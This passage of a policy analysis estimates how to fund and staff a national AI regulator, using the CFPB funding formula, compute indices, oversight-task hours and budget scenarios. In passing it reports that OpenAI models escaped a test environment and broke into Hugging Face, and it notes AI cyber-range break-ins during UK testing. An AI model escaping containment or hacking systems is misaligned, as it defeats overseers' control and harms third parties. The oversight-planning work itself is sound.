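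There is a strong case that compute can be measured. Christoph points out that cloud providers already log and bill it by the hour for each chip. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a developer could record all its computing jobs, convert different chips to a common unit and publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. They designed this method to verify that developers are slowing down, and a required slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat than a budget formula would. They think their basic method would not withstand that pressure, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. With an e of 0.5, a 6% undercount would cut the regulator's budget by about 3%.

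Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reports how it divides its compute and promises to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. Anthropic could stop this voluntary reporting at any time, so a funding law would have to make it compulsory.

Other measures of workload have similar gaps. Incident counts may seem more relevant than chip counts, but they depend on what the law makes companies report. California decided that the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A California budget indexed to reported incidents would not have reflected the best-known incident of the year.

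The argument from roughness supports a modest index better than a strong one. With an exponent of 1, a mistake in the growth rate compounds into billions of dollars. A small exponent with a floor leaves room for a legislature to add money when it sees a need. Supporters also assume that a formula protects the regulator from politics, and the United States has tested that assumption.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

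The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US law on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and tried to keep its budget out of the yearly appropriations. The Federal Reserve transfers whatever amount the bureau's director finds reasonably necessary, up to a cap:

cap = 12% × the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 × growth in government pay since then

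The cap rose from about $598 million in fiscal 2013 to $823 million in fiscal 2025, or less than 3% a year. Because the formula uses the Federal Reserve's expenses from a single year, the cap does not grow with consumer lending or the Federal Reserve itself. The formula protects the bureau's purchasing power, which is a much smaller commitment than indexing a budget to computing power.

A trade association of payday lenders challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that it broke the constitutional rule that the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and its permitted purposes, and that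 the bureau's law does both. On that reasoning, Congress could fund an AI regulator through a standing formula.

Congress can also change a formula. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut the bureau's 12% to 6.5%, which would have taken the 2025 cap from $823 million to about $446 million. Republican senators first proposed zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this did not qualify for reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, while the 6.5% version did. Annual appropriations bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so in that way the formula was easier to cut than an ordinary budget. However, the bureau's funding, unlike an ordinary budget, would not lapse if Congress did nothing.

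That cut was public, and senators had to vote on it. The bureau could also lose funding without a vote, because the law let its director request less than the cap. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, requested nothing from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter, saying the bureau needed no more money because it already held about $712 million.

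In November 2025 the Justice Department went further. The law says the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the department's lawyers concluded that this meant profits. Since 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying banks more interest than it earned, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer, and the bureau warned that it would run out of money early in 2026. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December 2025. Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million in January 2026, while litigation over his plans to dismiss most of the staff continued.

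An AI regulator's funding formula could close some of these gaps. The law could require the full transfer each year without a request from the director, and name a funding source that nobody can redefine as empty. But it could not make the executive branch hire people, as the FDA's 2025 staff cuts showed.

Indexing the budget to compute would also open it to disputes over what counts as compute. The bureau lost access to money in a dispute over the meaning of "earnings", a word with a long history in accounting, and "compute" has no settled definition. An administration that wanted a smaller regulator could adopt a narrower count or understaff the office that does the measuring. To guard against this, the law would have to specify the method, require publication of the figures and assign the measuring to an office whose own budget does not depend on the result.

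## How much capacity AI oversight needs

Any formula for funding an AI regulator needs a starting budget, and nobody yet knows the right one. One way to get a figure is to list the regulator's tasks, estimate the hours each one takes and multiply by staff costs. The estimate below is for one national office that oversees the leading American developers. Some of its inputs come from published figures and others are guesses, which readers can replace to get a new total.

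### Developers and models

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026. A US office would probably start with these six. A wider law would reach more companies. Curl put the number of leading developers at around 40, and the EU AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30.

Models are harder to count. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that there were two public models trained with more than 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They forecast that the number above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 will rise from about 30 to 165. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its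 aggressive one.

The real count seems closer to the conservative scenario. Thomas found only a handful of models above the training compute threshold on the market in July 2026, and Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with less compute than the threshold. Kumar and Manning had assumed that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go into training models for release. If developers spent more of their compute on experiments and on serving customers, fewer models would have crossed the threshold. Some developers do not publish their training compute, so the real count could be higher than Thomas's.

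Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. That number is much steadier, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The estimate here uses a slightly higher figure of 18 a year, or three for each developer, because Epoch AI counts a model and later versions of it as one, while an office would want to test a new version that had new abilities.

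The office would also have to look for companies that do not register. Epoch AI finds large models from lesser-known developers by searching public benchmarks for scores that match those of models known to have used more than 10^25 operations in training. Some models will come from abroad. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. An American office could not inspect Z.ai, but it could run its existing tests on the model at little extra cost.

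### Machine time and expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published unusually clear figures on how much work a test takes. In late 2026 it tried out Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI models attempt to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

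Running the test was cheap by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and its fastest cost $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. At those median prices, the 23 runs cost about $7,000.

AISI has not said how many people built the network. Ten specialists working for the five months would have spent about 6,700 hours on it, which would cost $2.1 million at $500,000 a year for each specialist. Even with only three specialists, their time would have cost about ninety times as much as the runs.

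*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, a 2026 study of an AI agent built into health records, found a similar imbalance between computing and human work. Computing cost $25,334, but 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing the criteria for marking the study's 823 test cases. At $200 an hour, their time would have cost about $184,000.

Machine time can be expensive when a test is hard. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in advanced mathematics and spent $125,606, or about $14,000 a model, with 62% of the money spent on failed runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of a given level of performance fell, and that running some models on a single coding benchmark cost thousands of dollars. Such costs can be too high for a university group, but a government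 office with a budget in the tens of millions could easily afford them. The estimate allows $100,000 of machine time for each model, enough for seven tests the size of AutoformBench.

An office also has to replace its tests as models outgrow them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built a series of harder networks, and models beat the hardest as soon as it was ready. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, judged Claude Mythos Preview to be near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

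### The hours for each task

The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals, gives a fair idea of what such an office would do. Its outline, published by Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The table adds testing and inspection, and its last three columns show the hours per item at three levels of oversight for the same six developers.

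| Task | Main staff | Number a year | Document review | Regular testing | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a developer's safety framework and regular reports | Analysts, lawyers | 6 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Read the safety documents for a new model | Engineers | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Test a model before and after release | Engineers, scientists | 18 | – | 2,000 | 2,000 |
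| Investigate a serious incident | Security engineers, investigators | 6 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Inspect a developer's premises | Engineers, inspectors | 6 | – | 800 | 12,800 |
| Bring an enforcement case | Lawyers | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Build a major test | Engineers, scientists | 4 | – | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Management, rule-writing, security and hiring | Managers, lawyers | 1 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
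| **Total hours** | | | **29,800** | **130,200** | **210,200** |
| **Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours each** | | | **19** | **81** | **131** |

The estimates of hours for reading reports and visiting premises are the best supported. Under regular testing, they total 1,600 hours for each developer, close to the 1,500 a year that the Federal Reserve spent on the average bank company in the research on supervisory hours. The estimate of 2,000 hours for testing a model is about twice what the clinicians spent on a single medical use of AI, but a general-purpose model has several kinds of risk to test. The hours for building a test come from the ten-person guess about Zero Energy.

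The figures for incidents and enforcement are the weakest. Six serious incidents a year is plausible after the four break-ins of summer 2026, but nobody has published how long it takes to investigate one. The 6,000 hours assumed for an enforcement case equal nearly four people working for a year, which could be far too few against a large company's lawyers.

The cost of oversight depends heavily on pay. The UK institute's total spending is roughly $320,000 a year per staff member. The European Commission's platform team spent about €309,000 per full-time equivalent in 2025, and the SEC's examinations division planned to spend about $512,000 per full-time equivalent in fiscal 2026. The estimate assumes $500,000 a year for each engineer or scientist and $300,000 for each other staff member, including overheads. It also assumes that engineers and scientists do all the work of reading model documents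 and building and running tests, and half the work on incidents and inspections.

On those assumptions, document review costs about $6 million a year, regular testing $35 million and evaluators inside companies $55 million, including machine time. If each engineer cost $1 million, as Thomas estimates, regular testing would cost $58 million. Halving the time to test a model would cut the middle estimate from 81 people to 70, and doubling it would raise the estimate to 104.

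The totals are close to what some existing teams have. The EU AI Office had 71 people in its safety and compliance units in July 2026, and campaigners want 160 by 2030. The Commission's platform team used the equivalent of 138 people. In the United States, the testing centre could receive at most $10 million in fiscal 2026, enough to review documents but not to test regularly. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, a little over half of the middle estimate. The $100 million he proposed and withdrew would be much more than the most thorough level needs.

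### What makes the workload grow

The next table gives the extra staff the office would need if its workload changed.

| Change | Document review | Regular testing | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more developer, with an average share of models, incidents and cases | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Each of the six developers releases one more model a year | under 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The office has to build eight new tests a year instead of four | 0 | 17 | 17 |
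| Twice as many developers, models, incidents and cases | 9 | 45 | 90 |

In the middle column, doubling the industry raises staff from 81 to 126, a 55% increase. That is close to bank supervision, where doubling every bank's size took about 1.5 times the budget. The match is partly luck, because it depends on guesses about the central work and compares doubling the number of developers with doubling the size of banks.

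The cost of building tests depends on how fast models improve, not on how many companies there are. One network can test every developer's models, although by December 2026 AISI had tested only OpenAI's on Zero Energy and expected to test other developers' later. If the models of six companies improved twice as quickly, testing them would take more test-builders even if the companies released no more models. A regulator that planned its budget only by counting companies or models would miss this increase.

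Smaller developers add much less work. If a law covered 24 more companies and the office spent only 200 hours a year reading each one's documents, it would need three more people.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The other two federal proposals would rely on independent organisations for testing. The estimate assumes eight resident evaluators at each developer, or 48 in all. These evaluators and their managers account for the 50 extra people and most of the extra $20 million in the last column.

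Resident staff could see things that a visiting team might miss. A developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists, and the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, not from a product on sale. The SAFE AI Act would let the US testing centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A regulator could hardly check compliance from published documents, and would need people who could examine and understand training runs in progress.

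The evidence from resident bank examiners supports giving examiners time and close contact with a firm more firmly than it supports posting them there permanently. An office could therefore start with four residents at each developer, which would bring the total to 107 people, and send visitors to check their conclusions. Rotating the residents, as bank agencies rotate their team leaders, would lose more expertise in AI than in banking, because an engineer who has learned one developer's systems has to start again at the next.

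Timing is another difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to recruit 48 evaluators, but only if the office has money to hire before its duties begin. Developers' fees would probably arrive too late for that, as the UK's levy on platforms did.

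The auditors in the White House accord cannot replace public inspectors, because each company chooses and pays its own and the pledges are voluntary. The six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 but have no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors' reports could still save a regulator time if it had the staff to check some of them.

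### How far AI tools could cut the hours

AI tools would probably save the office time, and the saving depends heavily on how long it takes to check their work. *GDPval* (2025) analysed a simple way of working, in which an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. With one attempt, the expected time is:

hours with AI = hours to check the attempt + (chance the attempt fails × hours to do the task by hand)

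Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours by hand, and a model fails at it half the time, leaving the expert to redo it. If checking the model's work takes one hour, the expert spends six hours on average and saves four. If checking takes four hours, the expert spends nine and saves one. Better models lower the failure rate much more than they shorten the check, and checking is a large part of what a regulator does. An inspector deciding whether a developer's safety claim is true cannot accept a summary without looking at the evidence.

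Models can already do some of the technical work. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with human experts on experimental research and found large differences between the humans, and no clear sign that more computing would have put the humans ahead of the models. An office could reasonably use such models to try out test designs overnight. In the health records study, a language model wrote marking criteria for 823 cases for $14, while clinicians spent 919 hours writing 1,646 sets.

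Suppose AI tools cut the time for reading documents, building tests and running them by 40%, and for investigating incidents by 20%, but saved no time on inspections, enforcement or management. The middle estimate would fall from 81 people to 63. However, if models, incidents, cases and new tests each increased by 20% a year, the office would need 81 people again in a little over two years.

Several things limit how much further the saving could go. Most of the best tools come from the companies the office would oversee, and a regulator could not use a developer's model as the main judge of that developer's safety. It could use a rival's model, or run an open-weight one on its own machines, though that model would be some months behind. Mistakes in a test also matter more when a fine depends on it. Constantin reports a misconfiguration in Zero Energy, and in an enforcement case the developer's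 lawyers would use an error like that to contest the findings, so people have to check the tests as well as the results.

The companies also have AI tools, so they might send the office more and longer documents, much as the Irish data protection authority has received more and longer complaints.

### Three ways to fund the middle estimate

The middle estimate starts at $35 million and rises to $82 million in the fifth year. It assumes that models, incidents, cases and new tests each increase by 20% a year while the number of developers and the central staff stay the same, which doubles the hours of work needed in five years. The table also assumes that pay and prices rise 3% a year. The 20% growth rate is a guess between two forecasts. Epoch AI expected the number of models near the largest training run to grow 11% a year, while Kumar and Manning's forecast for models trained with more than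 10^25 FLOP implies growth of nearly 60% a year.

The compute index follows the square root of the computing power of chips sold. At recent growth rates, that would raise the budget by 58% a year, so the law caps growth at 20%. It also stops the budget from falling. The last column shows a scenario in which developers' revenue falls by 40% and chip sales halve in the third year. All figures are in millions of dollars.

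| | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 3, with a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | 35 | 41 | 57 | 82 | 57 |
| Appropriation rising 3% a year | 35 | 36 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| Cost recovery from developers, legislature sets the total | 35 | 36 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| Cost recovery from developers, office sets the total | 35 | 41 | 57 | 82 | 57 |
| Compute index, capped at 20% a year | 35 | 42 | 60 | 87 | 50 |

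The second and third rows are identical, although taxpayers pay in one and developers pay in the other. If a legislature approves the total each year and raises it by 3%, charging developers does not change how many inspectors the office can hire. For years, industry fees have covered the SEC's budget, but Congress kept that budget flat. Cost recovery lets funding grow with the workload only when the law also lets the office decide what to spend, as New York's law largely does, or sets the amount in some other way.

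The capped index comes close to what the office needs only because the cap happens to be close to the growth rate of its work. With a cap of 40%, the office would have $188 million in the fifth year, more than twice what it needs.

The table shows how the budgets affect inspection in the fifth year, when developers release about 45 models. It assumes that an office short of money cuts all its tasks in the same proportion.

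| Funding path | Models the office can test in full, out of 45 | Hours for each if it tests all 45 | Who could squeeze the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation rising 3% a year | 22 | about 1,000 | The legislature, by leaving the budget alone |
| Cost recovery, legislature sets the total | 22 | about 1,000 | The legislature, in the same way |
| Cost recovery, office sets the total | 45 | 2,000 | The government, by freezing hiring; developers, by contesting their bills |
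| Compute index, capped at 20% a year | 45 | slightly over 2,000 | Whoever sets the cap or counts the compute; the government, by freezing hiring |

The 3% rise covers only higher wages and prices, so the office still has 81 people in the fifth year, when it needs 164. It can either test every model half as thoroughly as before or test half the models as thoroughly as before. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the office cuts every task equally. If the office did all its other work in full, it would have no hours left for testing models.

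The better-funded office would have to double its staff in five years while competing with developers for engineers. If it could not hire enough of them, some of the money would go unspent, as it did with the Commission's platform fees, and the table would overstate the office's coverage. An office that sets its own total budget could also spend more than it needs, since only developers see the bill directly. Publishing the budget with a short explanation of the hours behind it would let others check its spending.

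### A year in which revenue falls

The slump doesn't change the appropriation, at least until the legislature looks for savings, so the office could still test 21 of that year's 31 models in full. With the index, the floor keeps the budget at the previous year's $50 million, enough for 27 models. Without the floor, the budget would drop to $36 million, enough for only 19.

The need stays at $57 million in the table because a slump could raise or lower it. Struggling developers might release fewer models, but they might also cut their safety staff or rush out a product, which would make more work for the office.

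Cost recovery gives the office a steady income if the law divides a fixed total among the companies. If a developer that pays 30% of the bill closes, the others pay 43% more. They could afford it, since the full $57 million is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the levy were instead a fixed percentage of revenue, a 40% fall in revenue would cut the office's income to $34 million. A cap based on profit, like the EU's for platforms, would leave most of the bill to taxpayers or the few profitable companies.
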